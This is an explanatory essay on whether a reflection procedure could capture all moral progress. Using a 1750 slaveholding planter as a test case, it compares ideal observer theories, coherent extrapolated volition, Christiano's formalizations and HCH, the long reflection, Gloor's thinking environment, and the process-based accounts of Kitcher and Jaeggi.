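# Whether a procedure of reflection can capture all moral progress

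## What would it mean for a reflection procedure to capture moral progress?

People change their values when they learn more, listen to others and think again. Many philosophers use this as the basis for a standard, on which a person's better values are the ones that person would reach by reflecting long enough under good conditions. A *reflection procedure* is a specified version of this idea that takes people's present values and the conditions for thinking about them, and returns revised values. Other philosophers doubt that such a procedure could produce every moral improvement, because improvements have also come from new concepts, new experience, conversion and social struggle. The dispute belongs to ethics and to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims are and what, if anything, makes them true.

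In a hypothetical case, a man in 1750 owns a sugar estate and the people who work it. He gets as much time as he wants to think, true answers to every factual question he asks, and honest critics, some of them formerly enslaved. Does he come to reject slavery?

There is a decent case that he does. Many of his beliefs about the people he owns are false, and he can now find that out. He also already thinks it wrong to seize an Englishman's labour or sell his children, and his critics can keep asking him how the people he owns are different.

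The case against starts from how the planter came by his beliefs. Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, follow the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson in holding that people who gain from an unjust arrangement tend to misjudge its victims, and that their daily experience seems to confirm the misjudgment. Where masters deny people schooling and confine them to menial work, those people get little chance to show what they can do, and the masters take this as proof of incapacity. More facts might correct that mistake. It is less clear that they would have changed the mind of an aristocrat in pre-revolutionary France whose letter Buchanan and Powell take from Alexis de Tocqueville. To judge by the rest of the letter, she was a caring grandmother. Yet she knew that the leader of a local tax protest had died on the wheel and thirteen others on the gallows, and she mentions this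 in passing and approves of the example. Buchanan and Powell conclude that some success against injustice may have to come before people can see properly what progress would be. If so, the good conditions the planter needs for reflection may include a society that has already begun to free its slaves.

Much also depends on which procedure he follows. The most familiar is *reflective equilibrium*, which John Rawls set out in 1971. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. A person starts from moral judgments, looks for principles that account for them, and adjusts each to the other until they agree. In the narrow version, the person mostly tidies up existing views. In the wide version, the person also weighs rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from psychology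 to economics, and may give up any starting judgment.

Rawls wanted people to start only from *considered* judgments, which they make when they are reasonably well informed, calm, and have nothing to gain or lose from the answer. The planter fails that last condition on slavery, so his verdict on it should not count at the start. This helps only partly, because his views on property, rank and who is fit to govern whom may well still count. Rawls also let people discard judgments they make with hesitation, and this could exclude the unease the planter feels at an auction, which may be his most accurate moral perception. Critics of the rule make a similar point about someone on the far right who feels a faint pull toward equality. Defenders of the method concede that a person who starts with an unshakeable commitment to something monstrous may still hold it at equilibrium. They compare him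 to a creationist who follows scientific procedure and still gets unreasonable findings.

### Which changes count as progress

*Moral progress* is change for the better in moral beliefs, concepts, motives, conduct or institutions. Buchanan and Powell measure it against the status quo and assume no endpoint. They work from examples, which raise the question of whether it matters how a change came about. Homicide rates in Europe fell roughly fiftyfold over five and a half centuries. If kings and markets achieved the early part of that decline simply by giving people more to gain from peace, then life improved without anyone's values improving. In 212 the emperor Caracalla extended Roman citizenship to all free adult men in Roman territory, and some historians suspect he did it to get taxes and soldiers. Buchanan and Powell count a change as moral progress in the robust sense only if it improves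 people's moral capacities or comes about through the use of those capacities.

A reflection procedure returns values, so failing to capture a change counts against it only if the change was an improvement in values. If Caracalla only wanted taxes, his edict involved no such improvement and is not a counterexample. The claim worth arguing about is therefore the *capture claim*, that one reflection procedure, fixed in advance, can in principle output every improvement in values. This is narrower than the claim that reflection yields all moral progress.

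Buchanan and Powell sort moral progress into ten types, and the planter could go through most of them. If he already believes that a master must not maim his workers, and stops doing it because he finally takes that belief seriously, he is complying better with a norm he already accepted. If he comes to think that nobody may buy a human being, the norm itself has changed. The same thing happened when people came to condemn duelling and footbinding or, in the other direction, stopped condemning loans at interest and interracial marriage. He might also acquire a concept he lacked, such as that of a natural right, an entitlement that exists whether or not any law recognises it. (A much later example is sexual harassment, a concept victims could use to describe the wrong done to them.) Or he might come to see the people on his estate as his equals in moral standing, which means they matter morally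 in their own right as much as he does. The remaining types are a better understanding of virtues such as honour, better motives, better moral reasoning, and better ideas of justice and of what morality itself is.

These changes make different demands on a procedure. With compliance, there may be nothing new to discover, and the hard part is acting on what one already believes. After years of reflection, a planter can become a convinced abolitionist and still go home and buy three more people. Buchanan and Powell suspect that better concepts and better reasoning are moral progress only insofar as they lead to better compliance, motives or virtues. On that view, this planter may have made no moral progress. Buchanan and Powell are also mainly interested in change across whole societies, which one planter's conversion does not bring about.

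Argument seems naturally suited to producing new norms, but it is harder to see how it could produce new concepts, because someone would have to reason their way to an idea they cannot yet state. The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams denies that moral progress ever needs new concepts. She holds that people only come to understand their existing concepts more deeply. Buchanan and Powell reply that she needs a way to tell a deepened concept from a new one, and that she does not provide it.

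Peter Singer calls the spread of moral standing "the expanding circle", but widening the circle is progress only when it takes in the right beings. A society that grants standing to sacred objects, and does people real harm as a result, has widened its circle and gone backwards. A procedure that simply included more and more beings would therefore not capture this kind of progress.

### What "capture" could mean

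Even if reflection would make the planter an abolitionist, it is still unclear how that reflection relates to the wrongness of slavery. "Capture" can be read in three ways, each implying a different relation.

On the *constitutive* reading, his rejection of slavery is an improvement because the procedure outputs it. This fits *idealizing subjectivism*, the view that what is valuable for a person is what an idealized version of that person would value, and because that version would value it. The idealized version might have full information, consistent beliefs, or freedom from biases the person disowns. Part of the appeal is that people can then be wrong about their own values without there being any moral facts outside everyone's attitudes. If the planter would drop slavery once he understood it, he is already making a mistake by his own lights. (Proceduralism about moral progress, on which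 a change is progress because of the kind of process that produced it, is a close relative.)

The word "because" matters in that definition. Someone could agree that ideal thinkers would value exactly the right things but add that they do so because they have noticed what is right. A moral realist would naturally say this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) defines the view thinly, as the claim that moral claims purport to report facts and some of them are true. Only some accounts add that the facts do not depend on human thought. That addition matters for questions about reflection, so *moral realism* here means the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or would think after reflection. For such a realist, slavery was wrong in 1750 whatever the planter would have concluded, and his conclusion can at most be evidence, like the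 testimony of a careful witness. This is the *evidential* reading, and some advocates of reflective equilibrium use the method in this way, without claiming that it tracks the moral truth perfectly.

*Why idealize?* (Enoch 2005) uses a watch to illustrate the difference between tracking a fact and making it true. People keep a watch's battery charged because the time doesn't depend on the reading, and a weak battery can make the reading wrong. If the reading determined the time, they wouldn't have this reason to care about the battery. The example challenges anyone who holds that reflection makes values right but still insists on good conditions for it.

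The *coincidence* reading assumes the least about explanation. It requires only that the procedure's outputs match the improvements, whatever the reason.

The three readings have different implications if the planter completes the procedure and still endorses slavery. On the coincidence reading, the procedure has missed an improvement, and a single miss refutes a claim about every improvement. On the evidential reading, a generally reliable procedure has made a mistake, but its results may still count as evidence. On the constitutive reading, it seems the procedure has missed nothing, at least relative to him, because his idealized self endorses slavery and there is no further standard by which he errs. This holds even if his neighbours' idealized selves would condemn him. Most people will find that hard to accept. A subjectivist can reply that the procedure must have been carried out badly,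 but then has to explain what "badly" means other than that the planter ended up in favour of slavery.

### One procedure for everything, or one for each improvement

Two claims that sound alike differ enormously in strength. If *i* stands for an improvement in values and *p* for a reflection procedure, they are:

- For every *i* there is some *p* that outputs *i* (∀*i* ∃*p*).
- There is some *p*, fixed in advance, that outputs every *i* (∃*p* ∀*i*).

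Every lock has a key, and it does not follow that one key opens every lock.

If anything can count as a procedure, it is almost trivially true that every moral improvement can be reached by some procedure. For example, one procedure could return the rejection of slavery whatever the person now thinks. Another could just as easily return the endorsement of slavery, so showing that such procedures exist achieves little. The only improvements that no procedure could reach are those that nobody could write down as an output.

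The master-key claim is the capture claim, and people disagree about it. But swapping the quantifiers isn't enough to make it interesting. Someone who already had the full list of improvements could write one enormous procedure that looks up the planter's values in a table and returns better ones (assuming that improvements on the same starting values are compatible with each other). The words "fixed in advance" are meant to exclude this. A procedure that picks values at random can also output any improvement, but it can output any atrocity too, so the claim must require the procedure to return the improvement reliably and in preference to the corresponding mistake. The claim must also exclude the instruction "return the best values", because it doesn't describe how to find them.

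To capture moral progress, a reflection procedure must meet a demanding standard. Its author has to write it without knowing what the improvements are, and without relying on the idea of "better" in the instructions, even implicitly. The procedure must then lead a planter in 1750 to accept natural rights, and lead people today to accept whatever their descendants will be ashamed of them for missing.

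The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Singer's related complaint that wide reflective equilibrium is "close to vacuous", since its defenders meet each criticism of the method by incorporating it into the method. T. M. Scanlon, who defends the method, grants most of this but replies that it still forbids declaring a class of judgments justified before the process starts, or leaving a class of considered judgments out of it. A defender of the capture claim who responds to every missed improvement by adding the missing ingredient to the procedure runs a similar risk, since a series of repaired procedures supports only the claim that each improvement is captured by some procedure or other.

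The capture claim is also about what is possible *in principle*. Rawls doubted that anyone could survey all the principles and arguments that wide reflective equilibrium requires. The claim could be true even if he was right, and even if most real planters refused to have the conversation. To object in principle, a critic has to assume that the planter has all the time, memory and patience he could use, and then identify an improvement that reflection still would not produce.

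Other objections concern whether the procedure is useful in practice. Buchanan and Powell observe that if valid norms are those an ideal procedure of reasoning would yield, then anyone's present beliefs about which norms are valid are speculative, because people always reason in conditions that fall short of the ideal. Estimates of how far short are also partly guesswork. So the capture claim could be true and still give very little help to someone who has to make a decision soon.

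Some critics want a "more sophisticated formalism", a richer formal model of how values change. They object that a reflection procedure is a function from values and conditions to revised values, so whoever writes it down settles at the start what values are and what counts as thinking about them well. They want a model in which a thinker can come to represent possibilities that the starting description had no room for, change through an experience or a political fight without being persuaded by an argument, or revise the standard by which a change counts as progress. Buchanan and Powell come close to allowing the last of these. They call their account provisional and dynamic, allow for types of progress that nobody can yet imagine, and suggest that people might one day refuse to call an improvement progress if it involved serious moral harm. But they present the provisional part as a stance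 about knowledge, compatible with realism and with its rivals, and their account doesn't rule out that a procedure written today could return results that would astonish its author. To defeat the capture claim, a critic therefore has to produce an improvement that the richer model can express but that no single procedure, fixed in advance, could return.

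## How do the proposed reflection procedures work?

Philosophers devised the older reflection procedures to explain what moral claims mean, or what makes something good for a person, and never expected to carry them out. The newer ones mostly come from people looking for a goal they could safely give to a very powerful AI system, so they had to specify details the philosophers could skip, such as how long the reflection lasts and what format the answer takes.

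### Ideal observers and informed advisors

In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that to call an act right is to say that any *ideal observer* would react to it in a certain way, roughly with approval. This observer knows all the non-moral facts and can picture them all vividly at once. He has no personal stake in the matter and no emotions aimed at particular individuals, such as jealousy or self-love. He is consistent and otherwise a normal human being. Firth excluded moral facts from the observer's knowledge because the definition would be circular if the observer already knew which acts were right.

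Firth's observer hardly deliberates. He has all his information from the beginning and reacts to it, so he has nothing to learn and no need to decide when to stop. He also does not start from anyone's present values. The opinions of the sugar planter of 1750 play no part, which keeps the planter's interests from biasing the result but also makes Firth's theory at most a limiting case of a reflection procedure.

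In a 1986 paper, Peter Railton takes a person's good to be what an idealized version of that person would want for him in his actual position. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and wants a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. His idealized version, Lonnie-Plus, has full and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body, mind and circumstances and makes no mistakes in reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

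This is an account of what is good for Lonnie. A slaveholding planter's fully informed advisor might well tell him to keep his estate if it makes him rich and content. For moral questions, Railton uses a different standard, which counts everyone's interests equally. But the planter refuses to do this, so on slavery the standard already includes much of the improvement he has yet to make.

Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), applies the advisor to reasons for action. On his view, what people have reason to do is what their fully rational selves would want them to do in their actual circumstances. A fully rational self has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates well, which includes making its desires more coherent and unified, much as in reflective equilibrium. Smith uses the case of a squash player who has just suffered a humiliating defeat to show why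 the rational self should advise rather than set an example. If the player were perfectly calm, he would walk over and shake the winner's hand. But the actual player would hit the winner with his racket if he got that close, so his rational self would advise him to leave the court.

Smith also holds that fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given situation. If he is right, the planter's advisor and an enslaved worker's advisor end up agreeing. If they wouldn't agree, Smith's account implies that there are no reasons of the kind moral claims presuppose. (Critics of both theories doubt that a single advisor could take in what very different lives are like.)

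Theories of this kind later attracted people thinking about AI. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, argue that human values are complex and hard to specify, and recommend "ideal preference" theories as a promising basis for machine ethics. The best-known procedure of this kind, Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, dates from 2004.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

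*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) begins with a man called Fred who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, calls Fred's choice of box A his decision, and uses *volition* for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

In this example, Fred's decision differs from his volition only because he lacks one fact. Yudkowsky then imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer and considers what he would want the code of a superintelligent AI to look like. To answer, Fred would need years of education, new skills, and a way to answer moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask. Today's Fred might not recognise the person he would become. Some of his current wishes still apply, though. He may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he would not want an AI to fill the solar system with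 paperclips.

Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), is that the AI should work out what humankind would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had matured further together. It should act where those wishes agree. The AI predicts what the planter would come to want if he sat down with his critics, without anyone deliberating in the ordinary sense.

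The "people we wish we were" clause covers conflicts within one person. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve because, he says, Steve hurts people. An AI that could inspect Fred's mind might find that he simply hates Steve, but also that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that his wish to become a person without hatred would grow stronger over the years. Yudkowsky would then leave the murder out of Fred's volition. The clause could also correct the planter's volition if he wants to live up to some ideal of fairness or Christian charity, but not if he only wishes he were a richer planter.

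Yudkowsky includes the clause about growing up together because people change their minds in company. He doesn't want to extrapolate the person someone would become alone in a padded cell. He wants the prediction to include social forces that contribute to "niceness", and suggests that the process may exclude some influences as not worth extrapolating, such as the most appealing trash television. This comes close to breaking the rule against relying on "better" in the instructions. He can reply that the extrapolated people would decide what to exclude, but the starting version has to settle which influences shape those people before they can decide.

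Yudkowsky handles disagreement with some rough measures. *Spread* is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are. *Muddle* is how far those wishes contradict each other, as with someone who would reject a banana if given one and complain if not. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as he is now. At short distance he would readily agree, at medium distance he would agree only after long education and argument, and at long distance he would find the wish incomprehensible.

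*Coherence* is strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes. The wishes must be predictable and free of muddle, and no strong disagreement may oppose them. How strongly and clearly people hold a wish counts as well as how many hold it, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Preventing something takes less agreement than steering the world toward one particular outcome, and a wish at long distance counts more towards stopping an action than starting one. For example, if people's distant future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons nobody can now follow, the AI should not fill present lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

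Applied to 1750, CEV would give enslaved people a say, because it extrapolates everyone alive. That is a large advantage over a procedure that consults only the planter. But it isn't clear which standard of agreement would apply to abolition, which both prevents a great harm and takes the world a long way from its current arrangements. And if some planters still believed in slavery after extrapolation, their views would get more weight the more settled their philosophy was.

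Yudkowsky dropped these rules from the core of the proposal two days after writing them. He had come to think of CEV as an *initial dynamic*, a starting process that works out what solution people want and can then be replaced by it, perhaps with something that extrapolates nobody's wishes. Rules that require compromise would make it too hard to replace the programmers' first attempt. He rejects a process that simply gives each person their own extrapolated wish for a similar reason. Individuals acting separately could never rewrite the rules for how their wishes interact, whereas a collective process could still turn itself into an individual one. The population could also change, since programmers would begin with the humans now alive, whose extrapolated wishes might give chimpanzees a say in the next round.

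One of Yudkowsky's stated aims is to capture moral progress. He wants the extrapolation to go far enough to find the common modern practices that people will one day see the way they now see slavery. His candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. He doesn't put any moral theory into the process directly, but he expects the extrapolation to arrive at any chain of moral reasoning that would persuade every human who heard it with an open mind.

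That makes the result hard to check. Yudkowsky considers letting a "Last Judge", a person chosen for tolerance, look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But he thinks a good future is bound to contain something that horrifies people today, just as even most abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A judge might veto an improvement because he wasn't ready for it, but without a judge, a serious mistake could go unnoticed. Yudkowsky leaves open whether to use one. Under his design, if people's wishes prove too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI must not guess, and should call a programmer or shut down.

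*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, gives a later, simpler definition. The AI does what existing humans would want if they knew everything it knew, thought as fast as it did, understood themselves perfectly and had more self-control. It acts to the extent that most of them would predictably want the same things.

### Christiano's 2012 formalization

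CEV leaves the central operation, extrapolation, for a future AI to learn. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano tried to write the goal down precisely enough that it has a definite meaning even though nobody can compute it. *Indirect normativity*, Nick Bostrom's term, means specifying a goal by a process that would determine it, instead of stating the goal itself. Christiano claimed that, to his knowledge, his version was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he didn't think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

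The definition first specifies one person. Researchers put a volunteer in a closed setting, record what information goes in and how the person responds, and define the person as the simplest model that fits those records. Nobody has to find this model or understand how a brain works, because the records are supposed to single it out. In the discussion thread *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano responds to the worry that minds are fragile and that a slightly wrong model would go badly astray. He thinks fragility helps, because such a model would soon make predictions that contradict the records.

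The next step puts this modelled person in a hypothetical environment with very powerful computers, where they can spend centuries thinking about what is good. The person could also use the computers to simulate other people to talk to, or to build better tools for thinking. The person starts with whatever values the volunteer had at the time of the recording.

In the end the person returns a *utility function*, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number according to how good it is. The AI outside aims to make that number as high as possible, and it doesn't need to run the centuries of thought to do so. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical blog post, compares this definition of the utility function to "the number of primes less than 2^(2^100)", which is easy to state but very hard to calculate exactly. A mathematician can still estimate the number of primes, and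 Christiano hoped that an AI could likewise reason about what the person would probably conclude.

Some readers objected that this was only an overly elaborate way of handing a philosophical problem to imaginary people. Christiano handed it over because people who face a possible catastrophe have reason to concentrate on surviving it and to leave as much philosophy as they can to someone with more time.

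*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* raises a better objection, about what the model should include. Hunger could be left out because hungry people tend to be less generous and think less clearly, or included because knowing what hunger is like seems to be part of why people care about the hungry. Whoever writes the definition has to make such choices at the start, and each might affect the values that come out after centuries. The same is true of the choice of volunteer, since a procedure that began with the planter would be very different from one that began with someone working on his estate.

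The output format also limits the answer. A deliberator who concluded that moral questions don't have numerical answers, or that nobody should maximise anything, would have trouble expressing that as a utility function. The blog post's objection is that a utility function assumes consequentialism, the view that only outcomes determine which acts are right. That is somewhat too strong, because the function could score whole histories and give a lower score to any history with a broken promise.

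Christiano later separated the two ideas in the proposal. He considered one of them, identifying a person by simplest model, mostly obsolete. He thought the other, which he called "explicit" extrapolation, was probably more important. It defines people's extrapolated values by what they would actually do in a favourable environment.

He then changed the environment too, for two reasons. An AI able to acquire power might still be unable to reason about such an abstract definition, and the hypothetical people would live very differently from real people and might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones. In the newer version, the deliberators live in the real world while their AI protects them. They say what they want their own future to look like, and they can delegate the question to later people, who may understand it better. The AI only has to work out what such people would say,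 which should be easier than working out what centuries of thought in an imaginary room would produce.

In the newer version, the AI is supposed to steer toward a different future if the people in a possible future report that things have gone badly. But wiser people in that future might realise that something in their past was a mistake and keep quiet, because reporting it would mean that they never existed. Christiano acknowledged that he didn't know how to handle this. It could be a serious problem for moral progress, because the people best placed to recognise a mistake may exist only because of it.

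### HCH: consulting copies of oneself

Another of Christiano's procedures replaces the long deliberation with a very large number of shorter ones. In Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a man called Hugh has a machine that answers questions exactly as he would if he had the same machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", which is recursive like the process.

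If the planter were Hugh, he might start by asking whether he may own another man. He could ask one copy what the evidence shows about the man's abilities, another what he himself would say to a master who owned him, and a third whether his answers are consistent. Each copy could divide its question again, so no one has to hold the whole argument in mind or think for centuries.

HCH returns answers to questions, so it doesn't have to produce a final list of values. Christiano offered it as the best way he knew to define "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, but said it had plenty of problems. A commenter called cousin_it raised one of them, that the definition may have many solutions, some of them weird. For example, if Hugh always repeats what the machine tells him, then a machine that always answers "yes" and one that always answers "no" both fit the definition. A designer can avoid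 this by limiting the depth, so that the last copy of Hugh in each chain must answer without a machine.

A designer could approximate HCH by replacing the perfect copies with an algorithm that predicts Hugh's answers. Christiano was unsure whether such a system would keep reflecting Hugh's judgment. A more guarded Hugh is less likely to accept an argument that corrupts him, but he also makes the system less capable. Being guarded can also limit moral progress, since a Hugh who rejects every unfamiliar thought will reject some good ones. In addition, the copies learn from one another only through answers to questions. If the planter would change partly by living differently for some years, it is hard to see which copy would do that.

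### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill propose a procedure that real people would carry out in public over a long time. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord suggests that humanity should first reduce the risk of its own destruction to a low level. It should then spend a long period, which he calls the *long reflection*, working out what kind of future is best before it takes steps it can't reverse. Ordinary life would continue during this period, and people could still make discoveries and improve their societies. They would need to be confident enough about the general direction before each irreversible step, but they wouldn't have to settle every question.

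In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill explains the length of the reflection by the length of the future it would shape. People sensibly spend a few minutes choosing a restaurant for a two-hour dinner and months choosing a career. A civilisation that could last millions of years might sensibly spend centuries deciding what to do with them.

In the long reflection, the people who start deliberating die, and others who grew up with different assumptions take over. A planter convinced that slavery is right may never change his mind, but his granddaughter may find his opinions embarrassing. Christiano's procedure lacks this source of change because it relies on a single volunteer.

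The long reflection is also the least specified of the procedures. Ord and MacAskill don't say exactly how people would vote, what would count as having reached an answer, or what happens to a minority that never agrees. MacAskill accepts that keeping the debate open requires some fixed arrangements, since a society that lets one group silence the rest has already ended the reflection. Those arrangements also embody values, such as freedom of speech, which the planter's society granted very unequally. Other critics fear that such a reflection would cut moral thinking off from practical life. The long reflection is best read as a family of procedures, and the claim that reflection can capture all moral progress requires one particular procedure from that family.

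### Gloor's thinking environment

In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Lukas Gloor, who writes on ethics from an anti-realist position, divides a reflection procedure into two parts. The *reflection environment* is the set of options a deliberator has, and the *reflection strategy* is how the deliberator uses them.

Gloor's "favorite thinking environment" is somewhere comfortable, such as a mansion by a lake in a forest, with a superintelligent AI advisor who knows the various schools of philosophy. The advisor should be neutral about values, although Gloor concedes that it can't be completely neutral, because nobody can do philosophy without some commitments about method. The deliberator can hold simulated conversations with historical figures and study how other people's reflection ended. The advisor can also set up virtual reality experiments with copies of the deliberator.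 One copy might read moral philosophers in a different order, feel emotions new to it, or live as someone of another sex, ethnicity or social class. The copies then write up what they learned. If a copy can't put an insight into words, the deliberator can let a copy choose the final values.

Gloor's environment offers the planter far more than true answers and honest critics. He could have a copy of himself live as a field worker on his estate, then let that copy decide. But nothing in the environment makes him run this experiment or trust the copy afterward. The deliberator chooses what to try and when to stop, and can state the resulting values in any precise format.

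The strategy therefore matters a great deal. Gloor places strategies on a range from *conservative* to *open-minded*. Conservative deliberators have what Gloor calls convictions, present opinions that they guard against change. At the extreme, they have made up their minds and gain nothing from reflecting. Open-minded deliberators try to learn as much as they can before favouring any view. They eventually have to give an answer, so they must become more conservative as they approach the end.

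A moral realist can simply say that people should form convictions once they know enough to see the right answer. Gloor thinks realism is probably false and that ideas such as doing good impartially have several defensible interpretations. He thinks no single moment for forming convictions is right for everyone, and that people partly have to create their values by committing to them.

He argues that open-mindedness isn't always best, for two reasons. People have to make many judgment calls to set up their reflection, and if they are qualified to make those, they may be qualified to form some moral convictions equally early. People are also more used to ordinary moral questions than to designing experiments on copies of themselves, so their moral intuitions may be the more reliable. A deliberator in the mansion who asks for an experiment about pleasure could spend centuries in the experiment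 and forget why it began. The outside world is also paused, so there are no poor people to help or factory farms to shut down, and a person may care less about such problems when nothing urgent depends on the answer.

Both reasons have some force, but the planter shows their limits. His familiarity with slavery is part of what makes his intuitions about it unreliable. Gloor partly allows for such cases. He says that open-minded reflection is clearly right for people with an incomplete grasp of the moral options, and he points out that intelligent and otherwise decent people have often failed to notice a moral catastrophe going on around them. But the planter probably thinks his grasp is complete.

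A slaveholder reflecting in Gloor's environment can end up endorsing either abolition or slavery, depending on whether he shields his belief in his property rights from revision. Anyone who uses the environment to defend the claim that a reflection procedure can capture all moral progress therefore also has to specify in advance a reflection strategy that would suit people with very different moral blind spots.

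### The procedures compared

| Procedure | Who deliberates | Starting point | What they can learn | When they stop | What they return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firth's ideal observer | An impartial, all-knowing but otherwise normal human | Nobody's present values | Nothing new; the observer already knows every non-moral fact | No process to stop | A reaction, such as approval |
| Railton's and Smith's advisor | A fully informed and rational version of the person | The person's own psychology and circumstances | All relevant facts; for Smith, also how to make desires cohere | When information and reasoning have no faults left | What the person should want or do now |
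| Coherent extrapolated volition | An AI predicts the wishes of all living humans | Everyone's present minds, including who they wish they were | What the AI knows, and what people would learn together | No set time; the AI halts if wishes are too chaotic | Shared wishes, possibly including a replacement process |
| Christiano's 2012 formalization | A model of one person | That person's values when recorded | Whatever centuries of thought and vast computing power allow | When the person gives an answer | A utility function |
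| HCH | One person and many copies | That person's judgment and one question | The copies' answers to smaller questions | When the top copy answers | An answer to the question |
| Long reflection | Humanity over generations | The values of a society safe from catastrophe | Whatever debate, research and experience bring | When people are confident enough for each irreversible step | A direction for the long-term future |
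| Gloor's thinking environment | One person, with an AI advisor and simulated copies | The person's values, guarded or open to change | Philosophy, simulated lives, new emotions, other people's reflection | When the person chooses | A precise statement of values in any format |

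## Is a change progress because good reflection would endorse it?

Any of these procedures could leave the planter in favour of slavery. Proceduralism about moral progress seems to protect the capture claim from that result, because on this view the right procedure determines what counts as better. If proceduralism is true, the capture claim looks true by definition, and no historical example could refute it.

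*Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) separates this ambitious view from milder ones using a distinction Rawls drew for justice. If the person who cuts a cake gets the last slice, the slices will come out equal. A criminal trial usually, but not always, convicts the guilty. In both cases, people can say what the right result is without mentioning the procedure. A series of fair bets has no separate standard for the right result, and whoever ends up with the money is entitled to it simply because nobody cheated. Rawls calls this *pure* procedural justice, and a pure proceduralist about moral progress thinks moral change works the same way. Someone who thinks reflection is more like a trial still has to show that it captures every improvement.

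### Kitcher's conversation

Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science who also works on ethics, comes close to the pure view in *Moral Progress* (2021). He thinks of ethics as a social technology. Early humans cared about one another enough to live in groups, but not enough to avoid constant trouble, so they invented shared rules. The rules created new problems, and people needed a way to revise them. Kitcher thinks the right way is a conversation that meets these conditions:

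- Everyone whom the outcome could affect takes part.
- All participants have the best possible factual information.
- They regard one another as equals and with mutual sympathy.

The conversation begins when someone who wants relief from a situation raises it for discussion. If the group agrees that the situation is urgent, members propose responses, try them out and assess them. They can consider the matter settled when everyone affected would endorse the response. Kitcher writes that a change in moral practice is progressive if it "would be retained in an indefinitely proceeding sequence of justified resolutions". He defines moral truth last, as belonging to the moral judgments that stay stable in the long run as people keep using the method.

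The participants in this conversation would probably reject slavery, because the people the planter owns would raise it and he couldn't settle the question without them. But he can't join the conversation until he regards them as equals and sympathises with them, and by then he has already learned most of what he needed to learn. The first condition also settles a good deal in advance. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* notes that it is tricky for Kitcher to say who counts as affected. Chimpanzees can't take part, so someone has to decide whether anyone should speak for them before the participants can consider whether they matter.

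Kitcher finds these conditions by studying history. He takes the movements for abolition, women's equality and LGBT rights as clear cases of progress, and looks for the kind of conversation they came closest to. This isn't circular, because he can identify cases of progress before knowing what makes them progress, just as people could identify water by pointing at rivers long before they knew what it was made of. But the cases support the procedure, so he can't be more confident in the procedure than he is in the cases.

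### Jaeggi's learning process

Rahel Jaeggi, a philosopher in the Frankfurt School tradition, also gives the process priority. In *Précis* (Jaeggi 2025), a summary of her book *Progress and Regression*, she says that progress concerns how a society changes and that people can't identify it just by judging the results. A hiker makes progress by getting closer to a summit, but the inventor of the telephone wasn't trying to get closer to the smartphone. He had a problem, and its solution led to further problems and solutions. Jaeggi thinks social change works like the telephone's development. She agrees with Kitcher that progress is movement away from a problem, and concludes that people understand what is good by understanding progress, not the other way round.

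Solving problems isn't enough for progress, though. Jaeggi imagines a farming society with a famine after months without rain. The food shortage is a first-order problem. If droughts come regularly and the society never builds grain stores, it also has a second-order problem, because something in its institutions or beliefs prevents it from responding. A society makes progress when it can overcome such blockages, or, as she puts it, when it has learned to learn. It regresses when its learning becomes blocked.

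On this view, an improvement that simply happens to people doesn't count as progress. Jaeggi says that if she woke up one morning able to fly, it would be strange to say she had made progress in flying, even if she had always wanted to fly. Similarly, a plantation colony that gave up slavery only because a foreign navy forced it to would have a much better law, but it might have learned nothing. Jaeggi asks for more than Kitcher does. His definition depends on what an ideal conversation *would* keep, so a change can count as progress even if nobody ever held that conversation.

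Jaeggi has a political reason for allowing many paths of progress and not setting a fixed destination. If all societies are heading to the same place, some are further along than others, and colonial powers have used that idea to justify ruling people they considered backward.

### Can people just see that something is progress?

Sauer (2025), in *Trust the Process*, objects that people can identify progress directly. Infant mortality has fallen from 40% to almost nothing. People no longer accept the rape of an offender's daughter as fair compensation for the rape of one's own. In many places, gay people can live without fear of violence. Sauer thinks these changes are progress because of what changed, regardless of the kind of learning that led to them.

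Sauer argues that learning is neither sufficient nor necessary for moral progress. At the Wannsee Conference of 1942, Nazi officials used what they had learned to solve the problem, as they saw it, of how to murder millions of people. A country that legalises gay marriage may gain no new ability to solve problems, but simply let more people use an institution it already has. He also compares moral change to giving up crystal meth. A person who stops taking it is in a better state, even if they stopped only because someone locked them up.

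Some of these examples don't bear on the capture claim. Lower infant mortality is good, but it isn't a change in values. Wannsee is no problem for Kitcher, because the victims were excluded from the discussion. Jaeggi can also answer it. She says that making a dysfunctional practice work again is not enough for progress, because regressive problem-solving might do that too. In her view, progress must also change how people learn and open them to new experience, and the officials at Wannsee had shut out nearly everything their victims could have told them.

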